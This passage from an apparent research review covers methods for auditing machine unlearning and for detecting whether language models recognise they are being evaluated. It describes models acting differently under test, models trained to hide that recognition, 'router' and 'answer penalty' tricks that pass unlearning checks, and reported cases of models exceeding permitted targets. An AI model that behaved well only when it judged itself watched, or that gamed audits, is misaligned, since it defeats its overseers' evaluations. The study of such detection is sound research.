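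Failure to relearn can also come from damage to the model's ability to learn. A simple control is to teach the unlearned model new, harmless facts using the same training settings and question format. If it can't learn those either, its failure to recover the old ones is uninformative. If it can, the auditor may report the amount of training, the range of settings and the kinds of text that failed to bring the knowledge back. How much recovery would count as a failure of unlearning depends on how a model that never learned the facts responds to the same training.

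## Comparing an unlearned model with one that never learned

A *retraining reference* is a model trained in the same way as the original model but without the data to be forgotten. Further training teaches the forgotten facts as well as recovering them, so an auditor has to compare what an unlearned model recovers with what the reference gains from the same further training. Probes need the same baseline, because a model's activations can distinguish things it never saw in training.

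In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) made image classifiers unlearn one class at a time, using four variants of one method. For each forgotten class, they averaged the activations of five pictures and counted how many other pictures of that class they could recognise by closeness to this average. They tested ten classes from each of two standard image datasets, CIFAR-10 and the more finely divided CIFAR-100.

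| Model | Recognised, CIFAR-10 | Recognised, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned (four variants) | 93.2% to 93.9% | 25.5% to 27.4% |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5% | 25.5% |
| Random weights, no training | 25.5% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the unlearned models never gave the forgotten label, but the class could still be identified from their activations far better than from the retrained model's. On CIFAR-100, the recovery rate was about 26%, but it was just as high for the retrained model, so it isn't evidence of leftover knowledge. It doesn't show that the unlearning worked either, because results varied so much between classes that ten were too few to establish equivalence. The researchers estimate that such a test would need about 40 classes.

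### Savings

Faster relearning of forgotten material is called *savings*. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described it in 1885, after memorising lists of nonsense syllables and measuring how much less work it took to learn them again. For a model, it can be written as

savings = 1 − (steps to relearn) / (steps for a model that never learned)

Ebbinghaus had to compare relearning with his own first attempt, and by the time he relearned the material he had also had more practice at memorising. With models, researchers can train an otherwise identical model that never saw the material and use it for the comparison.

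People born in Korea and raised by adoptive families in Sweden or the Netherlands relearn Korean sound contrasts unusually fast, although they have no conscious memory of the language. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, reproduced this effect in speech recognition models. They trained models on German and then switched abruptly to French. Within 4,000 updates, accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, about the same as with scrambled audio (25.4%). The models' French eventually matched that of models trained only on French.

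When the researchers retrained these models on German, they reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had never been trained on German. They also needed 12.8% fewer steps than models first trained on English, so most of the reduction came from the earlier training on German rather than from having started with another language. The traces of German were concentrated in the first four of the encoder's twelve layers. Swapping those layers with those of a model never trained on German reduced the advantage more than swapping later layers.

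A model that quickly relearns the invented fact that Myrorak's element is zoridium may have kept something of the fact, or it may only be familiar with the name, the answer or the kind of question. To distinguish these possibilities, Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, trained copies of a small language model in three ways. One copy learned the fact, another saw the same name and answer in separate sentences, and a third learned a wrong answer to the same question. Zhou then trained all of them on about 3,000 other facts.

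In all three repetitions of the main experiment, the copy that had previously learned the fact picked it up faster than the copy that had seen only the fact's parts. Having learned a wrong answer gave no such advantage. Earlier learning reduced the number of updates needed by about 18%, which is only roughly 0.7 of an update because teaching a fact from scratch normally took about four. The forgetting was only partial, so the first copy still favoured the right answer somewhat more before relearning began. The advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for this, although the adjustments could not remove every difference between the copies.

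In both studies, the models forgot because they trained on other material, without any deliberate unlearning, and the savings were modest enough that an auditor could easily miss them. In Zhou's experiment, the gap between copies with different training histories was largest after about two updates and had nearly closed after 16. An auditor who looked only at the end of a long relearning run would have found that every copy knew the fact, so auditors have to compare the models from the first steps.

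### Relearning that is too slow

Even if faster relearning than the reference is a sign of leftover knowledge, slower relearning may not be a sign of especially thorough removal. Mandal and Gottwald (2025) treated it as one in *UNO*, a study of unlearning in image generators. They made one model unlearn the handwritten digit 1 and another unlearn male faces. They then trained each on 20 of the forgotten images for 50 steps and measured how much the share of forgotten content in its output changed. They divided this change by the change in a retraining reference, so a model that relearns exactly as if it had never seen the images has a ratio of 1.

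With their method, UNO, Mandal and Gottwald got a ratio of 0.27 for the digit and 1.36 for the faces. Three other methods gave 0.26 to 0.29 for the digit and 1.33 to 1.53 for the faces. They concluded that the digit was gone and that the faces were still encoded in the weights.

The conclusion about the faces is reasonable, though each ratio comes from a single run and a sample of 128 generated images. The conclusion about the digit does not follow, because a model that had never seen a 1 would not be unusually slow to learn it. The unlearning may have left something in the weights that makes the digit harder to learn. In that case, someone could identify the removed digit by checking which one the model was slow to learn.

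General damage is another possible cause. Gradient ascent had the lowest ratio for the digit, 0.00, but it had also damaged the generator so badly that its images were unrecognisable. Teaching both models another new shape would help tell the two causes apart.

### How much references differ from one another

Training involves chance, so two references trained on the same data will not be identical. Zhou had planned to compare the three histories at a point where their answers were statistically equivalent, with a margin of 0.03 on a measure of distance between the models' answer probabilities. But copies with the same history and different random seeds were at least 0.040 apart on average, so even they would have failed the test. Variation between seeds sets a minimum for the margin, but it doesn't show how large a difference would be harmless in practice.

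The most thorough study of this kind of comparison is *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, July 2026). It used nine small open models from five families, each with five random seeds, for a total of 45 cases. In each case, Yang and Yeung taught the model four invented facts that it would later have to forget and four that it would have to keep. They built the reference model by repeating the same training without the four facts to be forgotten. They included facts to keep because a developer could otherwise unlearn perfectly by going back to the original model.

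They also retrained the reference three times in one case from each family. They measured the surprisal of the correct answer under the model in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). Nine in ten of the differences between retrainings were at most 0.93 nats in the family with typical variation and at most 2.92 nats in the Qwen family.

A reference model helps little if the auditor compares it with the unlearned model on the wrong questions. Comparisons usually use the same wording that appeared in training. Yang and Yeung found that models that looked adequate by this standard still retained the facts. When they reworded the questions, the correct answers had a surprisal 2.82 nats lower, on average, than they would have had under a model that had never learned the facts.

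### Why four controls can reject nothing

Yang and Yeung wanted a test that would work without a retraining reference, since a developer rarely has one. They used control facts, which were invented in the same way as the forgotten facts but which none of the models had ever learned. For each forgotten fact and each control, they computed

change = surprise of the unlearned model − surprise of the original model

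The original model is the one from before the invented facts were taught. Subtracting its surprise corrects for some facts being harder to guess than others. The controls correct for general damage, which raises surprise on everything and can look like forgetting. The unlearned model's changes should be about the same for forgotten facts and controls if it has lost the facts, and lower for the forgotten facts if it has kept some knowledge.

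A one-sided rank test compared the two groups by ranking all the changes from lowest to highest. If there are four forgotten facts and four controls, the strongest possible evidence of leftover knowledge is that the forgotten facts take the four lowest places. There are 70 ways to choose four places out of eight, all equally likely if the groups do not differ, so the p-value can never be lower than 1/70, or about 1.4%.

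That would be enough to reject a single model at the 5% level. But Yang and Yeung tested 16 or 20 unlearned models in each case, so they had to correct for the number of tests. Under their correction, the test can't reject any of 20 models unless the lowest p-value is at most 5%/20, or 0.25%. With four controls, the test could not reject any model, even one that had retained every fact.

In general, with m forgotten facts, n controls and K models, the test can reject something only if

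C(m + n, m) ≥ K / 0.05

where C(m + n, m) is the number of ways to choose m places out of m + n.

| Controls, with four forgotten facts | Possible arrangements | Lowest possible p-value | Can it reject any of 16 models? | Any of 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70 | 1.43% | no | no |
| 7 | 330 | 0.30% | yes | no |
| 8 | 495 | 0.20% | yes | yes |
| 16 | 4,845 | 0.02% | yes | yes |

Across the 45 cases there were 820 unlearned models. The test rejected none of them with four controls and 498 with 16. An auditor using four controls could have reported that none of the 820 showed a significant trace of the forgotten facts. Adding controls takes almost no extra work, because the auditor only has to run the models on them. Adding forgotten facts would require repeating the training and would change the experiment. Meeting the condition makes rejection possible, but with four forgotten facts the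 test may still miss a small amount of leftover knowledge.

The 498 rejections were spread unevenly over the unlearning methods. The test rejected 77% to 87% of the models from methods that train on particular questions about the facts to be forgotten, mostly because the models could still answer the same questions when they were reworded. Methods that edit the weights more directly, for example by subtracting the change that learning the facts had caused, removed the facts across different wordings but damaged the facts the model was supposed to keep.

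### Models whose answers are known

Yang and Yeung then ran the test on models they knew either contained or lacked the facts. They had set aside a group of question wordings for this purpose and used them only once.

| Model | Contains the facts? | Passed the rank test |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | yes | 0 of 45 |
| Retraining reference | no | 44 of 45 |
| Router | yes | 10 of 45 |
| Answer penalty | yes | 28 of 45 |

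The router sends any prompt that names the subject of a forgotten fact to the original model and every other prompt to the model that retains the facts. On the forgotten facts, it therefore behaves exactly like a model that never learned them. The test still usually detected the router, because the changes were exactly zero for the forgotten facts but not for the controls, whose answers came from a model with more training. A more careful router could probably avoid this mismatch.

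The answer penalty is cruder. It lowers the scores of the correct answers by a fixed amount just before the model chooses its words, without changing the weights. A one-sided test is poorly suited to catching this because it flags only models that are too familiar with the forgotten facts, and the penalty makes the model look less familiar with them. Yang and Yeung added a second check, which required the model's surprise to be close to the retraining reference's. This caught most of the penalised models, but in 12 of the 45 cases the penalty happened to bring the surprise close to the reference level, and the model passed every check that relied on its answers alone. Further training would expose such a model, because it relearns the facts at once.

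### Passing is not the same as never having learned

Of the 820 unlearned models, 322 passed the rank test. Passing meant only that the test had not detected leftover knowledge, so Yang and Yeung also ran an equivalence test. Its margin was 0.93 nats, the typical variation between retrainings. Only 28.0% of the models that passed the rank test were statistically equivalent to models that had never learned the facts (95% confidence interval 22.6% to 34.0%). For the typical model that passed the rank test, the gap between forgotten facts and controls was 1.93 nats, about twice the margin.

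The first attempt to turn these checks into a certificate failed on the retraining reference. To pass, a model had to meet the rank test, keep its surprisal on the facts it was meant to retain below 0.5 nats, and complete a *round trip*, in which the auditor teaches it the forgotten facts again and checks that it returns to its state before unlearning. If unlearning has damaged other knowledge, the damage should remain after the facts are back. Only 3 of the 820 models met all the conditions, but the retraining reference met them in only 1 of the 45 cases. Even the model from before unlearning, which had lost nothing, met the condition on retained facts in only 4 of the 45. The thresholds were too strict for any model to be likely to pass.

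The second version compared each model with the reference and allowed for the variation between retrainings. It certified 38 models in 15 of the 45 cases and none in the other 30. However, 29 of the 38 came from the Qwen family, which had the widest tolerance because its retrainings varied most. Only four models would have qualified if the narrowest tolerance of any family had applied to all of them. Erratic training should not make a certificate easier to obtain, so the tolerance also needs an upper limit based on the amount of leftover knowledge that would matter.

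The approach also failed on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, for a reason that affects any audit with control facts. Some details about the forgotten authors are easy to guess from the style of the rest of the data. The official retrained model had never seen those authors, yet its surprisal at the correct answers was only about 0.5 to 2 nats. Surprisal on the controls, which were new questions and answers, was about 8 nats. No realistic amount of unlearning could have raised surprisal on the forgotten facts to that level, so the test rejected every unlearned model.

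Controls are therefore useful only if they are as hard to guess as the forgotten facts would be for a model that never learned them. Yang and Yeung suggest a way to check this in advance. The auditor puts the supporting evidence for each fact in the original model's prompt and measures how improbable the answer still is under that model, compared with the model that learned the facts. If the difference is small, the facts are probably guessable. In a controlled experiment, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true difference, which they obtained from retrained models.

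### What a provider can show a user

A person who asks a company to delete their data has no access to the weights, so they cannot run any of these tests. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose that the company produce evidence of the deletion. For each text, the company compares the probabilities that the original and unlearned models give to its words. If the probabilities drop much more for the person's data than for data the company kept, this counts as evidence that the deletion took place.

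Several of the eleven unlearning methods tested did not produce a clear difference between deleted and retained data. An additional training stage creates this difference. It aims to lower the log-probability of the user's data by 6 nats per token while keeping that of other data near its original level. On the largest TOFU deletion task with an 8-billion-parameter model, this stage raised the average AUC for separating deleted from retained data from 0.944 to 0.997.

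This is evidence that the company changed a model's response to the user's data. It does not show that the weights no longer contain the data, because the comparison is with the original model, not one that never learned the data. A penalty on the correct answers, like the one that made Yang and Yeung's checks give the wrong result, would also produce a large drop.

The deployed system makes the problem more serious because it still uses the model that learned the user's data. An outsider might notice the unlearned model behaving oddly on the deleted data, so Tiwary and colleagues hide this by drafting every answer with the original model. The unlearned model only scores the drafts, and the system discards any whose probability has dropped too far. The researchers acknowledge that anyone who obtained the weights might be able to extract the deleted data from the difference between the two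 models.

### Models that never saw the data

A developer can avoid many of these difficulties by removing the unwanted material before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology that could help someone build a biological weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without a filter. The stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, or 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training. A gentler version used a classifier in the final phase of training to put harmless documents back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

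They measured the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, so they removed those that models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately and cannot compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

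The filtered models then resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subjects. Earlier defences, which developers apply after training, usually fail within a few hundred steps. The researchers also trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which is a better test of whether the knowledge is absent because it teaches very little about bioweapons. Models protected by *circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles the activations on harmful text, quickly regained their knowledge of the subject, so it must still have been in their weights. The filtered models' scores did not change.

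The filtered models could still use the kind of information removed from their training data if it was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract with each question. Filtering can support a claim that the weights lack certain facts, but not that the model is unable to work with them, which matters if the model can search the web. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models much worse at using the abstracts, but no defence withstood further training combined with an abstract in the prompt.

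The filtered models also resisted only a small amount of training in absolute terms, as O'Brien and colleagues point out. Someone who can run 100 steps can usually run many thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power, and note that the hazardous-knowledge datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. They also think that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text, where other studies of filtering had less success. If some documents slip through the filter, or the model can infer a fact from what remains, the model is not a clean reference for that fact.

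Work in 2026 has made the filters more precise. Removing a whole document because of a few unwanted sentences wastes the harmless rest, so *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the study used models of up to 1.8 billion weights and found that filtering reduced ability in the unwanted subject more in larger models. *DETER* (2026) adds that the method still worked when some of the labels were wrong, provided the model had enough training. The trend is encouraging, but the largest of these models is smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance* and far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

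Developers of biological models already rely on filtering. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, exclude the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. The data for ESM3-open, a protein model, exclude a large set of viral proteins.

### Legal standards

Courts and regulators have also had to decide what it means for a model to contain something, and none of the standards below requires comparing the model with one retrained without the data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addressed personal data in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. EU data protection law does not apply to anonymous information, so a developer may want to claim that a model trained on personal data is anonymous.

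The Board told authorities to judge each model separately, and did not adopt a general answer like the Hamburg commissioner's. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

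This standard sets an upper limit on a risk, and whether a model meets it depends on who can access the model. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, so its developer probably has to consider relearning attacks. The same weights might meet the standard if only a few employees could access them.

Two copyright rulings in November 2025 seemed to conflict over whether a model's weights can contain copies of its training data. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, because its weights did not store or reproduce them. A week later, in *GEMA v OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court held that two of OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had shown that simple prompts made the models output the lyrics of nine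 well-known German songs. The court considered the lyrics too long and complex for this to be a coincidence, and did not think it mattered that the weights held them only as numbers from which the model computes probabilities.

The two courts had different evidence. The Munich court could infer from the model's output that the lyrics were in its weights. The reasoning is much the same as in a comparison with a model that never learned them. In London, Getty argued that a model made by copying photographs is an infringing copy even if it stores none of them, and the judge disagreed. The Munich judgment was open to appeal, and in December 2025 the London judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

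These standards would differ in how they treat a model that has merely stopped answering. On the Munich court's reasoning, a filter that blocks the lyrics would prevent new copies in the output but leave the copy in the weights. Under the Board's opinion, a filter could make queries less likely to bring out personal data, but it would not stop someone who has the weights from extracting that data.

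## Checking that a model did not recognise a test

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026, it described a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. According to OpenAI, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. Astra's result is much weaker evidence about its behaviour in real use if Astra knew it was being tested. Forkast reports that in other tests, by the evaluation company Apollo Research, Astra showed evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort.

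Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence if the model recognised some of them. Suppose a model misbehaves in none of 300 test runs. If it took none of them for a test, the 3/n rule puts the 95% upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour at about 1%. If it recognised 40% of them, and always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the other 180 runs are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise one, and the bound rises to 1.7%. If it recognised 90%, 30 runs are left and the bound is about 10%. These figures also assume that the model recognises tests at random. It probably recognises extreme scenarios most easily, such as a chance to blackmail an engineer, and those are often the ones the developer most needs to know about.

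### Why there are no labels to check against

Recognition of a test varies from prompt to prompt and can begin halfway through a response, unlike a fact stored in a model's weights. To measure how well a detector of this recognition works, a researcher needs to know for each prompt whether the model took it for a test.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) explains why the obvious ways to label whether a model recognised a test are inadequate. The source of a prompt is not enough, because users sometimes try out tricks on a chatbot, and a model may treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request. Asking the model a follow-up question changes the input, so the answer may not describe what happened the first time. A statement in the model's reasoning that it is being tested counts as a positive label, but the absence of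 such a statement does not establish that the model failed to recognise the test.

### Reading the reasoning, or asking afterwards

Most recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. The usual measure of evaluation awareness is the share of these texts in which another language model finds a statement such as "This appears to be a test". That share is a lower bound on how often the model recognises a test, and it can fall even when the model recognises tests more often.

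The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured how often two Anthropic models recognised evaluations. Claude Opus 4.5 spontaneously mentioned being in an evaluation 11.0% of the time, and its successor, Opus 4.6, only 2.3%. But when the institute asked the models after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5%. An auditor who read only the models' reasoning would have reported that awareness fell by about four fifths.

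A model can also act on its recognition of a test without mentioning the test in its reasoning. Montoya, Haskins and Adams (2026), in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models trained to use Python type hints (optional notes on what kind of data a piece of code handles) more often in evaluations than in real use. They resampled the models' reasoning until a detector found no mention of an evaluation. In their main model, type hints remained 7.0 percentage points more common in evaluation-like contexts, and in a smaller model the gap was 65.3 points. The result shows that reading a model's reasoning can miss such a difference entirely. It does not show how often ordinary models behave differently in tests, because these models were trained to do so.

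Asking the model afterwards finds more cases, but the model may have recognised some of them only when asked. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the question lets the model review the whole conversation and combine clues it had not connected while answering. The 45.5% for Opus 4.6 could therefore overstate how often it recognised an evaluation at the time. It could also understate it, since the method relies on the model's honesty. The auditor also has to ask the same question about real conversations, because a model that always answers "yes" would seem to recognise every test.

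### Linear probes

A probe doesn't need the follow-up question because it reads the activations from the original response. Its direction is usually the average difference in activations between paired prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator".

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built such probes from 16 pairs for six open models. In every model, the probe at the best layer separated real users' chats from honesty benchmark questions with an AUC above 0.7. But the chats and questions also differ in topic and style, so a probe could separate them even if the model never recognised a benchmark question as a test. Random directions separated them less well, so the result depends on the probe's direction, but that direction may still be picking up style.

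They then compared the probe's score for each prompt with what the model wrote. A judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses. The judge's scores barely agreed with the probe's. Their rank correlation was below 0.19 at every layer of every model, and for four of the six models a random direction did at least as well. The models may often have recognised tests without mentioning it, or the probes may have measured something other than recognition. Without labels, the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

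Montoya and colleagues have somewhat better evidence for their probes, because the models also behaved differently in evaluation and deployment contexts. They trained linear probes on prompts unrelated to coding, then applied them to coding responses after removing every detected mention of an evaluation. The probes distinguished the two contexts with an AUC of 0.81 in the main model and 0.71 in the smaller one.

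### Turning activations into text

A *natural language autoencoder*, the method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic, produces a written description of an activation vector. It uses two further copies of the model under study:

1. The *verbaliser* receives a vector from a chosen layer, here about two thirds of the way through the model, and writes a few short passages about it.
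2. The *reconstructor* receives only those passages and tries to rebuild the vector.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for text that leads to an accurate reconstruction, and trains the reconstructor to make better use of the text.

The finished systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. The training does not require the text to be true, or even readable. To make the text start out in plain English, the researchers first trained both copies on another model's summaries of ordinary writing.

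To check a transcript for evaluation awareness, the researchers picked 50 tokens at random from the model's responses and generated a description for each. A language model then graded the descriptions, and the transcript was flagged if at least one referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, reports how often the descriptions indicated awareness of being tested in Opus 4.6. The rate was 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned this awareness. It was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, and under 1% in real claude.ai conversations that users had opted to share for training.

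Without labels, the researchers could not check individual results, so they checked whether the rate moved in the right direction when they changed how test-like a situation was:

- The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, in 7 of which the model never mentioned being in one. In transcripts of real coding work inside Anthropic it was 4%.
- On six evaluations, adding a direction for "this is a test" to the activations raised the rate, and subtracting it lowered the rate.
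- When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same. For example, they turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just run the experiment. Several of the differences were within the noise.

This is good evidence that the descriptions contain some information about recognition. A separate experiment suggests they can also capture something the model uses. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number after a system prompt that offered a reward for even ones, and it almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector instead. However, the original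 behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

A transcript without a flag is much weaker evidence. In the blackmail test, the method detected awareness less often than the model stated it outright, so it missed known cases. One reason is that it sampled only 50 tokens from a response of thousands. If recognition shows up at 1% of tokens, a sample of 50 misses it 60% of the time. The descriptions also did not mention a test even for tokens next to the model's statement, so sampling was not the only problem. Recognition could also lie in the 20% to 40% of the variance that the descriptions do not capture.

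False alarms are hard to estimate too. The researchers treated the 4% rate for real coding work as an approximate noise floor, but it comes from only 2 transcripts out of 50, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.5% to 14%. Both transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations. The verbaliser's descriptions often contain false statements about the input, which can be checked against the input itself, but there is no such check for statements about what the model was thinking. Because the verbaliser is a copy of the model, it might also infer from a coding activation that the text came from a benchmark, even if the original model had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this is less likely than with a follow-up question, because the verbaliser receives one vector and not the conversation. They advise using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions, since a rate of 20%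 does not mean that the model believed it was in a test 20% of the time.

Compute also limits the search. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so writing one for every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### A model that marks the tests it recognises

Donnelly and colleagues supplied the missing labels with a *model organism*, a model trained to have the property under study. Their model writes § in its answer when it takes a prompt to be a test, but does not discuss that judgement in its reasoning.

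The researchers first trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, on 164,470 documents about a fictional company whose "X100" models print § whenever they believe they are in an evaluation. They then told the model in a system prompt that it was an X100. It printed § but also reasoned at length about whether it should, so they had another model edit those passages out of the transcripts and trained the original model to prefer the edited versions.

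They checked the marker against the original model's reasoning. A judge looked there for remarks that the prompt resembles a test question, and for remarks that someone intends to test the model.

| Prompts | Original: "a test question" | Original: "someone is testing me" | Marker | Marker when told it is a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 34.5% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 44.5% | 1.5% | 63.2% | 83.3% |
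| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.5% | 14.0% | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| Blackmail and similar scenarios | 4.5% | 13.5% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| WildChat (real users' chats) | 7.5% | 9.5% | 14.8% | 62.1% |

The marker depends on whether the model thinks it is in an evaluation. When the system prompt said the interaction was not an evaluation, the marker rate fell below 1% on all 14 sets of prompts the researchers tried. But without such statements, the marker follows only one kind of clue. Across prompts, it correlated at 0.42 with the original model's remarks about test questions and at −0.09 with that model's remarks about being under test. The marker hardly ever appeared in the blackmail scenarios, even when the model had been told it was in a test, so its absence there is no evidence about whether the model recognised a test. The researchers consider those scenarios too unlike the training data.

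They used the marker to score three families of detector:

- ten linear probes, some trained on contrasting prompts and some on reasoning in which the original model mentioned a test;
- 22 ways of reading the Jacobian lens, the tool from the unlearning audits, by adding up the probabilities it gives to words about tests or real use;
- *activation oracles*, copies of the model trained to answer questions about a vector placed in their input, such as whether the model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment.

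All three came from the original model, so none contained information about what § meant. This matches a real audit, in which nobody has marker labels to train on. The researchers took activations from before the marker appeared, at eleven positions in the prompt, reasoning and answer. The detectors did best at a position just before the reasoning began:

| Prompts | Best probe (AUC) | Best lens reading | Best oracle reading |
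|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

(EvalAwareBench and Triggers are collections for studying evaluation awareness.) On Triggers, none of the three was reliably better than chance.

Even these medians are probably too high, because the researchers picked the best probe and the best readings by their scores on the same labels. The BBH figures are also suspect, because every BBH prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicts the marker with an AUC of 0.973. Without BBH, the medians fall to 0.527 for the probe, 0.657 for the lens and 0.562 for the oracle.

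The detectors might be better than they look. The marker misses some kinds of recognition, so a probe that correctly detected a model's suspicion about a harmful request could be scored as wrong. The model may also reach its conclusion while reasoning, after the detectors have read its activations. This can't fully explain the results, because on WildChat and Triggers the probes were near chance when they read activations deep in the reasoning. The training that hid the remarks may also have changed the activations enough that probes from the original model fit badly. Donnelly and colleagues tested only one organism, so they cannot tell how much this matters.

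One of the probes, built from the same 16 pairs of prompts that Heidari and colleagues used, had a median AUC of 0.485, no better than guessing. Yet adding the probe's direction to the activations raised the marker rate on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0.2%. A direction can control whether a model treats a prompt as a test and still be useless for detecting when it does. Heidari and colleagues made models mention tests more often by steering them, but this does not show that their probes detect recognition.

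### What a negative result is worth

Suppose a detector's scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for prompts that the model recognised as tests and one for the rest. The AUC then fixes the distance between their centres, in units of their standard deviation:

d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC)

Φ⁻¹ gives the point on a standard bell curve that has the stated share of the curve below it. For the best probe's AUC of 0.661, d is 0.59. If the auditor accepts false alarms on 10% of unrecognised prompts, the threshold is 1.28 standard deviations above the centre of the curve for unrecognised prompts, and so 0.69 above the centre of the curve for recognised prompts. Only 24% of recognised prompts score above this threshold.

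Now suppose the auditor believed beforehand that the model recognised 30% of prompts. Of 1,000 prompts, the model would recognise 300. The probe would miss 227 of these and correctly clear 630 of the other 700. The model would therefore have recognised 227 of the 857 prompts that raised no alarm, or 26%. A negative result lowers the auditor's estimate from 30% to 26%.

| AUC | Recognised prompts caught | Chance of recognition after a negative |
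|---|---|---|
| 0.661 (best probe) | 24% | 26% |
| 0.717 (best lens reading) | 32% | 24% |
| 0.81 (Montoya and colleagues' main model) | 48% | 20% |
| 0.96 | 88% | 5% |

Using several detectors helps less than one might hope. If the probe and the lens made independent errors, two negatives would bring the estimate down to 21%, but both read the same activations, so they probably miss many of the same cases. To reach 5% with a single detector takes an AUC of about 0.96. (The 0.81 in the table measures how well a probe separates contexts, which may not be how well it detects recognition.)

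A weak detector can be more useful for estimating how often a model recognised a test across many transcripts than for showing that it did not do so in a single one. The best probe flags 10% of prompts if the model recognised none of them, and another 1.4 percentage points for every 10% of prompts it recognised. If the probe flags 100 of 1,000 test prompts, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the flagged share is 11.6%, which would mean that the model recognised at most about 11% of the prompts.

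This works only if the auditor knows the probe's error rates on prompts of the same kind, and in the marker study those rates differed greatly between prompt sets. On EvalAwareBench, with an AUC of 0.512, the probe would flag 11% of recognised prompts and 10% of the others, so a flagged share of 10% would be compatible with any rate of recognition.

### Whether recognition changes what the model does

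A developer might concede that the model recognised the test but argue that this did not change its behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments on open models in which inserting or deleting remarks about being in a test had at most small effects on the answers. Those experiments measure only the effect of the remarks. In the type-hint experiments, behaviour still differed between contexts when no remarks were left, so changing only the text may leave most of the effect of recognition in place.

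Steering changes the activations instead. Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed the model's representations of evaluation awareness. According to the results quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere. The model may therefore be more willing to help with misuse after release than the audit suggested. But suspecting a test may also be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of someone really trying to misuse it.

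Steering results of this kind are hard to interpret because the added direction may also affect refusal directly. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the effect is related to the model mentioning a test. They found the units in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and other sentences in the same reasoning. They then held 5,000 of these units at their average activity for the other sentences. Across the models and benchmarks in their main experiments, between 12.6% and 51.8% of responses mentioned a test before the intervention, and at most 1.4% did afterward.

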